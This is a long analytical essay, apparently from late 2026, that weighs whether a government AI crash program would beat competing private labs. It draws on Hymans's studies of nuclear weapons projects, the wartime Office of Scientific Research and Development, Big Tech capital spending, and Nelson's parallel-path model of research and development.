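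The chips also appear to have arrived early. Berg and Ho expected American companies to own the equivalent of 27 million H100s by the end of 2027. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million worldwide by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. If the total tripled again in 2026, it is now about 60 million. If American companies own at least half of those, they have reached the projected number about a year early, without a national project.

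No publicly known training run has used those chips at the scale Berg and Ho described. They took Grok 3, at about 4×10^26 operations, as the largest run at the time. The largest known run since then, Grok 4, is only about a quarter larger, although companies now disclose less and may have trained larger models.

The chips are also not in one place. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to have enough computing power by the end of 2027 for over 225 GPT-4-sized runs a month. In 100 days, using the faster 8-bit arithmetic, the site could do about 3×10^28 operations, a quarter of Berg and Ho's lower estimate. A government that wanted to do a run as large as that estimate by then would have to link several sites or build one bigger than any company has planned.

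Political support is also weaker than Berg and Ho assumed. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI joined Anthropic that month in pledging to slow development, and paused training of its most capable models. AI executives then signed an accord with President Trump on the safety of frontier models.

Aschenbrenner's range of start dates for a government project extends to 2028, so he may still be right. For now, the administration instead intends to name more than two dozen AI companies "national champions" and help them sell abroad, according to a November report by Stan (2026), *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'*. The companies would remain separate, each with its own chips, so the plan would provide none of the gains from pooling.

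## The view that organization matters apart from money

The case for a crash program is mostly about quantities such as dollars, chips and gigawatts, but some people who study large research projects think how leaders run a project can matter as much as what they spend. On this view, two governments could spend the same amount on the same technology and finish decades apart because one let its scientists settle technical questions and the other didn't.

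### Seventeen attempts to build the bomb

Nuclear weapons are useful for studying such differences because many countries have tried to build them. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), the political scientist Jacques Hymans compared 17 projects in countries whose leaders had clearly decided to build a bomb. He left out countries that only explored the idea, such as Sweden and Nazi Germany. He measured the time from the decision to build to the first successful test or, for the few countries that skipped a test, to the first working weapons.

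| Project began | Built a bomb (years taken) | Gave up (years spent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1942–1964 | United States (3), Soviet Union (4), Britain (6), France (6), China (9), India (10), Israel (15) | None |
| 1970–2001 | South Africa (5), Pakistan (18), North Korea (29) | Syria (6), South Korea (8), Iraq (9), Brazil (12), Yugoslavia (13), Libya (33) |

Iran, the seventeenth country, had worked for about 26 years without building a bomb when Hymans made the list.

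All seven nuclear weapons projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later projects succeeded, in about 17 years on average. The 17-year average is weak evidence because it combines South Africa's five years with North Korea's 29. The drop in the success rate is stronger evidence. Hymans called his data "hardly unimpeachable" because governments hide these projects, but he found the same trend in other researchers' lists.

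He thinks technical difficulty can't explain the trend, because building a bomb should have become easier. Scientists had published most of the early secrets, and nearly every country that started a weapons program after 1970 had already run a research reactor for years. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling expected that within 10 or 15 years even fairly unindustrialized countries would have little trouble making a bomb.

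This argument counts against difficulty as the reason projects slowed down over time, but it doesn't show that difficulty was unimportant in any particular country. Enriching uranium takes precision machinery, very pure materials and many experienced engineers. The job could have become easier overall and still have been harder for Libya in 1970 than for Britain in 1946.

Hymans makes a similar argument about money in nuclear weapons programs. Iraq spent about $1 billion on its program during the 1980s and produced no highly enriched uranium, the material it needed for a bomb. In Hymans's *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (2013), the countries that built the bomb had an average income of $3,773 per person when they started, in 1990 dollars adjusted for local prices, while the countries that failed had an average of $5,520.

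The income comparison is weaker than it looks. Arms Control Wonk (2017), a blog on nuclear policy, argued that total economic output is the best single measure of a country's resources, and that income per person measures its level of development. China was very poor per person in 1955, but its government could draw on an enormous population, while Libya had oil money but only about two million people. Iraq's billion dollars was perhaps a tenth of what the United States had spent on the Manhattan Project, after inflation. The figures show that a fairly rich country can spend a lot and fail, but they don't show that money made little difference.

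He has better answers to two other explanations. One is that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, just when the success rate fell, held projects back. But its inspectors were weak until the early 1990s and missed Iraq's huge program until after the 1991 Gulf War. The slowdown also started before the treaty. In the table, the first four projects took three to six years and the next three took nine to 15. The other explanation is that the leaders of failed projects didn't want the bomb enough. But France tested a bomb less than six years after one prime minister decided to build it, even though several of his successors tried to bury the decision.

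### Scientists who control their own work

Hymans begins his own explanation with the fact that developed countries ran most of the early projects and developing countries ran most of the later ones. He thinks the important difference between the two groups of countries is in their state institutions. Borrowing from the sociologist Max Weber, he calls a state "legal-rational" if rules and customs discourage politicians from overruling officials on technical questions. In a "neopatrimonial" state, a ruler governs through personal loyalty, and officials expect him to interfere. Most states fall between the two.

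A nuclear project needs large numbers of scientists and engineers to be both careful and inventive. In Hymans's account, good managers give them ample resources and control over how they work, and win their commitment, usually by appealing to national pride. A ruler who relies on threats and bribes gets people who hide problems and avoid blame. If Hymans is right, a neopatrimonial leader who wants the bomb more will probably interfere more, which may slow the project down. Advocates of crash programs usually assume that more attention from the top speeds a project up.

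Iraq is the main example of failure in Hymans's *Botching the Bomb* (2012). After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein released his top nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from house arrest and put him in charge of a weapons project. The scientists were angry and patriotic, and for a while they made good progress. Then Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over. He set rival teams to work on problems that others had already solved, and demanded sudden changes of method when progress seemed slow.

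In 1987 Kamel asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the team building gas centrifuges to enrich uranium, how long the first one would take. Obeidi thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and answered one year. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the expensive rotor cracked on its first test run.

After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq also tried a crash program to make a single bomb within months from reactor fuel it already had, but that stalled too.

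China, the opposite case, was poor, isolated and in political turmoil, yet it tested a nuclear bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of its own target. Hymans gives much of the credit to General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project. Nie liked to say "As a manager, I am a servant," and he protected his experts from Mao Zedong's political campaigns. If the project had only kept to its schedule, it would have run into the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966 and sent many of the country's nuclear scientists to work on farms. China's nuclear submarine project suffered badly because of it.

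Buying the technology abroad didn't make up for bad management. Libya bought a complete set of uranium enrichment equipment from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, who sold nuclear technology illegally. When Libya gave up its nuclear weapons project in 2003, international inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates.

### What the critics accepted and disputed

In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), three scholars reviewed Hymans's book and he replied. The reviewers agreed that projects had slowed down and that bad management was one cause, but they disagreed with Hymans about how much of the slowdown it explained.

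Matthew Fuhrmann, a political scientist, pointed out that the Soviet Union had a neopatrimonial government and still ran the second-fastest nuclear weapons project in history. The United States was the fastest, but it scored lower than Britain, France, South Africa and Israel on the index of government capacity that Hymans used. Fuhrmann also thought the American speed was hard to explain without the Second World War, which gave leaders an unusually strong reason to hurry. He thought the case studies showed that management matters, but not how much compared with other factors.

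Gaurav Kampani, then a doctoral student at Cornell University, challenged the Iraqi case, arguing that Saddam had mostly left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987 and that they had achieved little in that time. He put much of the blame on Jafar, who kept his teams from talking to one another and insisted on his own design over a proven one. Iraq also lacked skilled workers and had weak industry. Kampani questioned whether the regime was the problem, since it had succeeded with ballistic missiles and with chemical and biological weapons.

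Hymans's article dates Kamel's takeover to the mid-1980s, but *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs 2013), a review of the book, dates it to May 1987. By then the project was about five years old, older than the Soviet project had been when it tested a bomb. Kamel's bullying can therefore explain why Iraq did badly in the last few years before the war, but not why it started slowly.

Hymans replied that his critics had oversimplified his theory. He said a country's institutions make good or bad management more likely but don't settle the outcome, and an exceptional person like Nie can overcome them. He added that China's government contained two factions, and the project did well when the more orderly one was in control. He accepted Kampani's summary that a neopatrimonial state is a necessary but insufficient condition for failure, and said this was what he had been trying to prove.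 He said leaders' determination had mixed effects, since Mao's interest in the bomb had both helped and harmed the Chinese project. He agreed that the subject needed more cases and comparisons across technologies, but he didn't answer the point about Iraq's industry.

He had also found an error in his book, which gave the correlation between government capacity and the efficiency of nuclear projects as 0.77. The correct figure was −0.57, which accounts for about a third of the differences between projects. He called the index very crude and put little weight on it.

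The reply makes the theory more believable but also harder to test. If a badly governed country succeeds, Hymans can credit a good general or a sensible faction, and if it fails, he can blame the government. He has a good argument about the Soviet Union, where historians have found that physicists kept a lot of independence inside the police state. But someone who looks for independent scientists after learning that a project succeeded is fairly likely to find some.

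There is also some doubt about how badly Iraq failed. The International Atomic Energy Agency estimated in 1997 that, without interruption, Iraq might have had a bomb in 1994 at the earliest, 12 years after the project began and only two more than India needed. Hymans thinks this estimate was too generous. The scholar Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later spent years in archives and interviewed scientists and officials from Iraq and Libya. According to the Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics*, a notice of a seminar on her work, Iraq "almost managed it" and Libya never came close.

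Braut-Hegghammer agrees that weak states struggle with these projects, but for a somewhat different reason. Arms Control Today's *November 2016 Books of Note* (2016) explains her argument that Saddam and Libya's Muammar Gaddafi weakened their state institutions to protect their power, and then couldn't manage or monitor their nuclear programs. In Hymans's account the scientists had too little freedom, and hers adds that the rulers couldn't tell what the scientists were doing.

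Kampani raised the same problem in the roundtable. A politician usually can't judge an expert's work, and secrecy makes this worse by keeping out other experts who could. Argentina's president Juan Perón hired an Austrian physicist, Ronald Richter, and in 1951 announced that Richter had achieved controlled nuclear fusion. Richter hadn't, and Argentina's own physicists, whom Perón had ignored, could have warned him.

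Scientists probably need competent people checking their results as well as freedom. The nuclear cases support the claim that bad management can waste a large budget, but they are much weaker evidence that good management can finish sooner than an ordinary, reasonably competent project. Nie's three years are the closest thing to a measurement of that speedup, and they depend on how realistic China's original target was.

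### How a wartime agency organized research

The Office of Scientific Research and Development, the American wartime research agency, is a better place to look for organization that saved time. It grew out of a committee that eight men started in the summer of 1940 with no staff and no precedent. Gross and Sampat report in their history of the office that it spent over $536 million, or about $9 billion in 2022 dollars, on more than 2,500 contracts.

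The office's first important decision was to pay universities and companies to do the research instead of building government laboratories. This was radical at the time, because the federal government funded little outside research except in agriculture. The office surveyed the country's laboratories to find out who could do what, then gave contracts to those that could start soonest with the people and equipment they had. It ignored complaints about fairness, and ten universities received over 60% of the money.

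The contracts gave scientists much of the independence that Hymans considers essential. A contract stated the problem and a date for the final report, but not the method. Vannevar Bush, the head of the office, called this "giving a man his head". Contracts often ran for only about six months, with an informal understanding that the office would extend them if the work went well. The office could review a proposal within a week and send a letter authorizing the work, weeks or months before the formal contract.

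Companies needed more persuading, since the government was asking them to take their best people off their own projects. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) reports that the office paid overhead at a rate of 50% to universities and 100% to firms. Patents caused more trouble, because the first contracts let the government decide who would own any invention. Several companies refused to sign because they might lose rights to things they had nearly invented already. The office then offered a second version that gave the company the first right to a patent and let the government use the invention for military purposes without paying. It kept the original version for most universities and for work that it had largely equipped itself, such as radar.

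Military officers helped choose the projects. According to Bush, most of the worthwhile ideas came from meetings between civilian specialists and officers who knew the problem in the field. Later the office sent scientists to the front, partly because soldiers who tested new equipment by themselves often misused it and drew the wrong conclusions. But the Naval Research Laboratory treated the office as a competitor, and the military replaced its liaison officers so often that the scientists had to keep starting again with new ones.

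Wartime radar research shows how quickly a well-organized project could move. Work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began in November 1940, several months before the contract was finished, and by January scientists were testing sets from the roofs of university buildings. The laboratory grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 people. Its engineers had to make many parts work together, so the government office overseeing the work kept most of the research in one place and rejected a proposal to divide it among several universities.

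The laboratory involved industry before its designs were finished. Manufacturers sent engineers there to learn about a device and help prepare it for production, and researchers followed their designs into the factories. Some of the speed came from earlier British work, because Britain had supplied the key component, the cavity magnetron, which produced the short radio waves that the new radar sets needed.

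Penicillin is the most useful case for separating the effects of organization from those of money. Doctors already knew that the mold killed bacteria, but nobody could produce much of the drug. The office held meetings with reluctant drug companies, passed information between them and arranged for the government not to prosecute them for cooperating, which might have violated antitrust law. It also helped them get equipment and ran the clinical trials. The companies paid for their own work on production methods.

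In 1942 the companies made about 40 million units of penicillin a month, enough to treat around 40 patients. In June 1945 they made nearly 650 billion, enough for about 650,000. Coordination was not the only cause of the increase. Another agency, the War Production Board, recruited 20 companies to build large plants, and the government helped pay for some of the construction. Still, the companies had made a fourfold gain by 1942, before most of that money arrived.

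The office also paid chemists to try to make penicillin artificially. They failed during the war, and their work may even have slowed the successful approach, which was to grow mold. Companies had less reason to build expensive plants for growing mold if chemists might soon make those plants worthless. Pursuing parallel approaches can therefore cause delays as well as add expense when private firms have to make the investment.

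In the malaria program, the office had to persuade competing companies to submit their compounds for testing. It let them provide some of the information in confidence, and over 100 companies and institutions eventually took part. Bush wanted more openness, while the program's leader cared more about protecting the companies. Many companies never signed formal contracts, perhaps because of the patent terms. Malaria fell sharply after General Douglas MacArthur ordered his troops to take atabrine, which was an older drug and not one of the new compounds.

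### How far the wartime model travels

Gross and Sampat are cautious about applying the office's lessons to other projects. They rely partly on books by people who worked there and wanted to defend it. The office was new, so it had few old rules to follow, and its budget was practically unlimited. Its spending rose from $6.2 million to $142.5 million over its first three financial years. Nobody ran a similar agency with the same money and worse management, so we can't tell from the office's achievements how much of its speed came from organization.

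Many of its scientists also had friends or relatives in the armed forces. By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, its research involved 78% of the country's leading physicists. The military both advised on most of the inventions and used them, whereas a new vaccine has to suit many private users. Research is also much larger now. The United States has thousands of capable companies and nearly 300 active research universities, which would be harder for an agency to track. Gross and Sampat add that coordination can do harm when one project's results are of little use to the others, especially if managers are short of time. Bush himself warned against using wartime methods in peacetime.

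They think the model suits emergencies with many urgent problems at once. For example, they argue that the American response to COVID-19 focused too narrowly on vaccines and could have used an agency to coordinate research on treatments, testing and hospital care. They also ask whether any crisis research programs failed, but leave the question unanswered. This is an important gap, since historians may remember the office largely because its side won.

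### What AI companies could copy

AI companies already have much of the organization that the office had to create, so copying it would help them little. The office had to connect university scientists with factories and soldiers. A company like OpenAI or Anthropic employs the researchers, controls the chips and sells the product, so it can start an experiment without a contract and learn from customers whether a new model works. It also doesn't need to be persuaded to put its best people on the problem.

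The leading companies keep many of their methods secret and presumably duplicate some of each other's work. The penicillin program suggests that a government could reduce this duplication without merging the companies, by arranging meetings where they share results and protecting them from antitrust law. The gain would probably be modest. If research effort doubles every nine months, even an arrangement as useful as doubling that effort would save at most nine months. Companies might also invest less if competitors could use their discoveries, which was a problem in the malaria program.

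Training a very large model seems to resemble developing radar more than searching for malaria drugs, since a change to one part of the system can affect the rest. That is a reason to keep the main team together. Small groups working separately could more easily test new training methods, as many laboratories did with malaria drugs.

The nuclear record is harder to apply to AI. Every country after the first was trying to repeat something it knew was possible, while no one has yet built the most advanced AI that forecasters discuss. Most of the failures also happened in countries with much weaker industry and government than the United States or China has today, so a mismanaged American AI project would probably not resemble Iraq's nuclear program.

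A national AI project could lose good researchers who dislike the government's choice of methods, since they can leave for a competitor or another country, as thousands of Yugoslav scientists and engineers left for better jobs in the West. Secrecy would also make the project harder to check. Customers and outside testers notice when a company's model is bad, but officials in charge of a secret laboratory might have to rely on what its staff told them.

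Commitment may be the hardest thing to reproduce. American scientists in 1941 mostly wanted to win the war. Many of the people a crash program for AI would need signed the 2026 open letter on pacing AI development, which asked for something close to the opposite of such a program. Their morale will matter less if AI systems take over more of the research. But someone will still have to decide which experiments get chips, and a politician could interfere with that decision as easily as Hussein Kamel interfered with Iraq's centrifuge program.

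## The view that competing private firms are already the fastest arrangement

Some people doubt that even a well-run government program could speed up AI. They argue that private companies already spend more than past crash programs did, that competition makes them try different ideas, and that a government takeover would waste months on reorganization.

### Spending beyond any past crash program

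Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan capital spending of $720–740 billion in 2026, by the count of Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. US GDP is about $33 trillion a year, judging from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), so the four companies' plans come to about 2.2% of it. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each peaked at 0.4%, as Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, calculated for Congress. (Berg and Ho's higher figure for the Apollo years covers all of NASA.)

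| | Spending in the year | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 2026 | $220 billion | 0.7% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | $195–205 billion | 0.6% |
| Microsoft, 2026 | $170 billion | 0.5% |
| Meta, 2026 | $135–145 billion | 0.4% |
| All four companies | $720–740 billion | 2.2% |
| Manhattan Project, peak year | about $130 billion at today's GDP | 0.4% |

Even Meta, which plans to spend the least of the four companies, matches the Manhattan Project's share. The companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone. The Manhattan Project and Apollo together cost $120 billion in 2008 dollars over all the years they ran, or roughly $180 billion at today's prices.

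The comparison is too favorable to the companies, though. Amazon also builds warehouses, and only about two-thirds of its third-quarter spending went to its cloud division. The companies also build data centers in other countries, and the economist James Hamilton pointed out in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that much of their AI investment went to imported goods, so it added less to American GDP than its size suggests.

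The biggest correction accounts for how the chips are used. Epoch AI estimated that the five best-equipped AI laboratories probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve customers. If the four companies' spending is divided the same way, less than a quarter of it, at most about $185 billion, pays for developing new models. That is nearly 0.6% of GDP, closer to one and a half Manhattan Projects than to five.

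Government money on top of this would drive up prices, as Berg and Ho warned, because supplies are already short. Baker (2026) reported in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter, and that businesses in some regions couldn't find construction workers because of the data center boom.

### Several companies, several bets

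Nobody knows in advance which research methods will work. When companies compete, different leaders can back different methods at the same time, while a single project may commit to one plan too early.

Anthropic, for example, reportedly spent only a little over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2024 and 2025. Then, as demand grew for AI that writes code and works as an agent, its annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. If a government had merged the two companies in 2024, the managers of the merged company might well have given most of the chips to the larger team. Competition also moved chips toward the company that wanted them most, since Anthropic could rent a data center that its rival xAI had built for itself.

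However, the competing firms may be less different than they look. The economist Sebastien Laye wrote in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025) that nearly all the leading research teams trace their origins to Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Researchers who trained in the same places probably share many assumptions about what is worth trying. The teams also duplicate some of one another's work.

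Splitting chips among rival companies also slows progress. Pooling the compute of the five largest laboratories would save roughly 9 to 11 months, so competition is faster only if it produces better ideas that save more time than that. Anthropic's revenue shows that a smaller company can make a product people want, but it is weaker evidence that several companies would reach a milestone such as the Automated Coder sooner than one large project.

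### What a takeover would cost in time

A merger would save time only if pooling gained more time than the reorganization lost. If a government combined the five laboratories and they worked at half speed for 18 months while officials settled who was in charge, they would lose nine months, about as much as they would gain by sharing chips.

Half speed isn't an absurd guess, partly because the laboratories use different hardware. Anthropic uses many of Amazon's Trainium chips, Google uses its own chips, called TPUs, and OpenAI relies mainly on Nvidia. Engineers would have to adapt a lot of software before one training run could use all three. Researchers also know many things they have never written down, such as which early signs mean a large training run is going wrong. A government could seize the code and the computers, but it would lose that knowledge if the researchers resigned.

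Laye described a forecasting workshop in which six professional forecasters and five AI policy experts discussed the government's role. They doubted that officials could manage AI development directly, because the people with the needed skills are highly specialized and work mainly for private companies. Laye favored looser coordination, modeled on Operation Warp Speed, the American program that sped up COVID-19 vaccines. He was certain this approach could produce AIR-10, a system that makes AI research ten times as fast, within a year, but he gave no calculation to support this.

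According to Stine, the Manhattan Project was originally estimated to cost about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but it eventually cost $2.2 billion and lasted until 1946. Work continued because in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a "blank check" for a project they knew almost nothing about. A peacetime AI project could hardly count on funding with so little scrutiny, because the AI companies are too well known for the government to take them over unnoticed, and their shareholders would probably go to court.

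Aschenbrenner's version, in which the government hires the companies much as the Pentagon hires Boeing, would avoid some of this disruption. But the more separate the companies remained, the less they would gain from pooling.

### Control by degrees

A government may gain control of AI companies gradually, without a single decision to take them over. Some researchers in AI governance expect this kind of "soft nationalization", in which the companies stay private. The government might begin by requiring reports on large training runs, then place inspectors inside laboratories, license customers, approve training runs in advance and appoint members of company boards. It would turn to full ownership only as a last resort. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* in The Cairo Review points out that the word "nationalization" can hide these differences in control.

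According to jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the Pentagon threatened in 2026 to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to change its terms of service. The dispute ended with the Pentagon labeling the company a supply chain risk.

A stronger intervention came on June 12, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Lawfare, Anthropic can't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. Fable 5 came back 18 days later. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) traced the order to researchers at Amazon, who had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards. Amazon's chief executive then told the Treasury secretary. Amazon sells computing power to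 Anthropic but also competes with it, and Rasser objected that the government had no trusted way to check one company's claims about another.

The order probably did little to slow research. It restricted access to finished models, and Anthropic could presumably keep training new ones. The models were also expensive to run, and Anthropic was subsidizing their use, according to Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), so the shutdown may have saved it money at first. But the order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company uses its models to do much of its research. A longer ban could have slowed that research considerably, and customers might have moved to other suppliers.

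If the government takes control gradually, it may cause much of the delay of a takeover with few of the gains. None of the 2026 orders gave a company more chips. Rasser proposed a permanent agency with clear legal powers to review the security of AI models, which should at least make government action more predictable. Some partial measures, such as giving AI companies priority for power equipment, could save time.

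### Where the nuclear analogy misleads

American officials have encouraged comparisons between AI and the atomic bomb. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) argued that such comparisons are misdirecting AI policy and that analysts have neglected three parts of the analogy: who controls the technology, how to make it safe, and the idea of a Manhattan Project itself.

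Gibbons found the analogy partly useful on the question of control. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a decision almost alone that may eventually harm millions of people. Many people worry about one person having so much power in either case. The analogy fails in how the harm happens, because a nuclear launch could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, while a released AI model does harm later, when people misuse it. She concluded that the US government needs time to deal with these threats, which is nearly the opposite of what advocates of a new Manhattan Project want.

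Other critics stress that AI came from private industry. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, wrote that governments have lost their chance to monopolize AI because the main developers, intellectual property and investment are all in private companies. The historian Adam Tooze made a similar argument in a 2026 Chinese column in 财新网, *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* ("No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project"). He traced AI to the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising, and thought the comparison with Los Alamos made the present danger look cleaner than it is.

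These are good reasons to expect a different kind of project, but they don't show that it would be slower. Private companies did much of the work on the atomic bomb too. A better argument that a national project would be slower is that it would lack the clear goal the Manhattan Project had. Everyone could tell whether a bomb had exploded, but experts still disagree about what would count as artificial general intelligence. Managers of a national project might spend months arguing over a target, or choose one that turned out not to matter.

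### Money that can dry up

The weakest part of the case for private competition is that the firms depend on revenue and investors. In the third quarter of 2026, three of the four big spenders had negative free cash flow, meaning they spent more on operations and equipment than they took in. The outflow was about $33.5 billion at Amazon, $9.1 billion at Alphabet and $2.1 billion at Meta (王 2026, *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*). Microsoft had about $18.6 billion left over. Alphabet's shares then fell 12.6%, their largest one-day drop since the company went public.

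Meta's shares had fallen 7% a week earlier, although its revenue beat expectations. Phillips (2026), in *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*, concluded that the AI boom depends on "the continued kindness of capital markets". The four companies still had a combined $62 billion of free cash flow over the previous 12 months, down from $209 billion a year before. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, at least $260 billion more than this year. Unless their income grows very quickly, they will have to borrow or sell shares to pay for it.

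None of these firms is close to running out of money. Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that Alphabet's cash outflow included a $5.2 billion European fine and that its cloud revenue doubled to $31 billion. Meta has over $82 billion in cash and securities and is creating a new class of shares that it could sell. Alphabet has signed $924 billion of future purchase commitments, so its spending couldn't stop overnight. However, S&P Global Ratings expects six of the largest spenders to have negative free cash flow in 2026 and 2027, and doesn't expect a recovery until 2029.

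If investors lost patience, AI progress would slow but not stop. Companies would keep their existing chips, and Epoch AI points out that they would continue adding more for years even if their spending stayed flat. But OpenAI's fourfold annual growth in compute would be much harder to sustain. Once the leading developers use most of the world's AI compute, total capital spending would have to more than double every year to keep up that pace. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach more than $4 trillion in 2029, about 12% of today's US GDP. Epoch AI thinks that is possible only if AI makes the economy grow much faster.

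A government could keep paying when investors wouldn't, at least for a while, but public funding can disappear too. Stine found that spending on the Manhattan Project, Apollo and energy research after the 1970s oil crises rose and fell rapidly. Energy research lost much of its support when oil became cheap again.

Investors also want products, which take chips away from research. Google says about half of its machine-learning computing power goes to its cloud business. Meta's agent, Muse, needs so much computing power that the company expects to profit from it only after large efficiency gains. A national project could use those chips for training, but it would then lose the customers who help pay for new ones.

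Private companies can also slow themselves down. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The shelved model already existed, and customers waited only weeks for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. But OpenAI also decided that month to pause training of its most capable models, which could delay advanced AI by much longer. A government in a hurry could order the company to resume training, but it would then have to deal with any faults that made the company stop.

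## How much time extra money can buy in one project

People who disagree about a national AI project often disagree about how much a bigger budget speeds up a project. American economists studied this question around 1960, when the Air Force was paying for fighters, bombers and missiles it wanted as soon as possible. They worked out how a manager can spend more to finish sooner, and why each additional month saved costs more than the last.

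### The time-cost trade-off

A manager can choose to finish a project earlier, but it will then cost more. Merton Peck and F. M. Scherer gave this time-cost trade-off its standard form in a 1962 book on weapons programs. They drew it as a curve that compares different schedules for the same project, such as one missile built in four years or in six. Scherer (2011) recalled in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* that they got the idea from people at Bell Telephone Laboratories.

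Peck and Scherer gave three reasons why finishing a project sooner costs more. The simplest is that the manager hires more people to speed it up, and each extra person adds less than the one before.

A manager can also overlap steps that would normally follow one another. For example, a company might order its factory tools before it finishes test flights. This saves months if the tests go well, but if they reveal a fault, the company may have to throw the tools away.

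The remaining method is to pursue parallel paths, trying several approaches at once so that at least one succeeds early. In May 1942, officials on the American atomic bomb project were supporting five ways of producing material for the bomb and expected each to cost about $100 million. They took four of them into production. The fifth, the centrifuge, had been one of the two favorites at the end of 1941, but it proved too difficult, and officials cancelled its plant less than a year later. If they had backed only the two favorites, they would have been left with one method.

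Each month of delay loses a month of the finished product's benefits, so a manager should keep paying for speed until saving another month would cost more than those benefits are worth. Governments that expect very large benefits from advanced AI, or fear that a rival will get it first, should therefore be willing to pay for a much faster schedule than a company would choose.

### Nelson's fighter aircraft

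In 1961 the economist Richard Nelson published a numerical example of parallel paths, which Scherer reproduces. The Air Force wants a new fighter and has several designs, but it can't tell which are good until it has built and flown prototypes. Each prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. The tests show that a design is good with probability 0.4, in which case finishing it takes another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor, and finishing it takes $100 million and 50 months.

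With one prototype, the expected cost is 10 + (0.4 × 50) + (0.6 × 100) = 90 million dollars, and the expected time is 20 + (0.4 × 20) + (0.6 × 50) = 58 months.

If the Air Force builds several prototypes at once, it has to finish a poor design only if all of them are poor. The chance that all n prototypes are poor is 0.6ⁿ, so the expected cost is 10n + 50 + (50 × 0.6ⁿ) and the expected time is 40 + (30 × 0.6ⁿ).

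| Prototypes built at once | Chance that all are poor | Expected cost | Expected time | Extra cost per month saved, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | |
| 2 | 36% | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | none (it saves money) |
| 3 | 22% | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $0.6 million |
| 4 | 13% | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $2.2 million |
| 5 | 8% | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $4.8 million |
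| 10 | 0.6% | $150.3 million | 40.2 months | $21.6 million |

The second prototype makes the project both faster and cheaper, because spending $10 million on another test is a good way to avoid spending an extra $50 million on a poor design. After that, the cost of each month saved rises quickly. Nelson assumed that each month of delay cost the Air Force $1 million, which makes three prototypes the best choice.

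No budget can get the expected time below 40 months, because testing takes 20 months and finishing a good design takes another 20. The Air Force could go faster only by shortening those steps or overlapping them.

A lucky project with a single prototype also finishes in 40 months. Extra prototypes don't make the best outcome any earlier, but they reduce the chance of taking 70 months from 60% with one prototype to 8% with five. If AI development worked like this, a crash program would remove much of the late part of a timeline forecast but leave the earliest dates about the same.

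The example also assumes that the designs succeed or fail independently. If all five rested on the same idea, so that they were all good or all poor, five prototypes would take 58 months, the same as one, and cost $130 million. This problem affects a single large AI project and, to a lesser extent, today's competing companies, whose researchers mostly trained in the same few places.

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959), written for the RAND Corporation, Nelson recommended parallel paths most clearly when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. The last condition matters a great deal. If each fighter prototype cost $40 million instead of $10 million, the second one would add $28 million to the total cost instead of reducing it, and would save about seven months.

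AI seems to meet the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on how much researchers can learn from small training runs. If small runs reliably show whether a new method works, laboratories can afford to test hundreds at once. If some methods fail only at full scale, each test costs about as much as a new flagship model, and even a rich government could run only a few.

### Testing one design at a time

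Scherer thought Nelson had left out an important alternative. Nelson compared only plans in which the Air Force builds all its prototypes at the same time. The Air Force could instead build one, finish that design if it is good, and otherwise drop it and start another.

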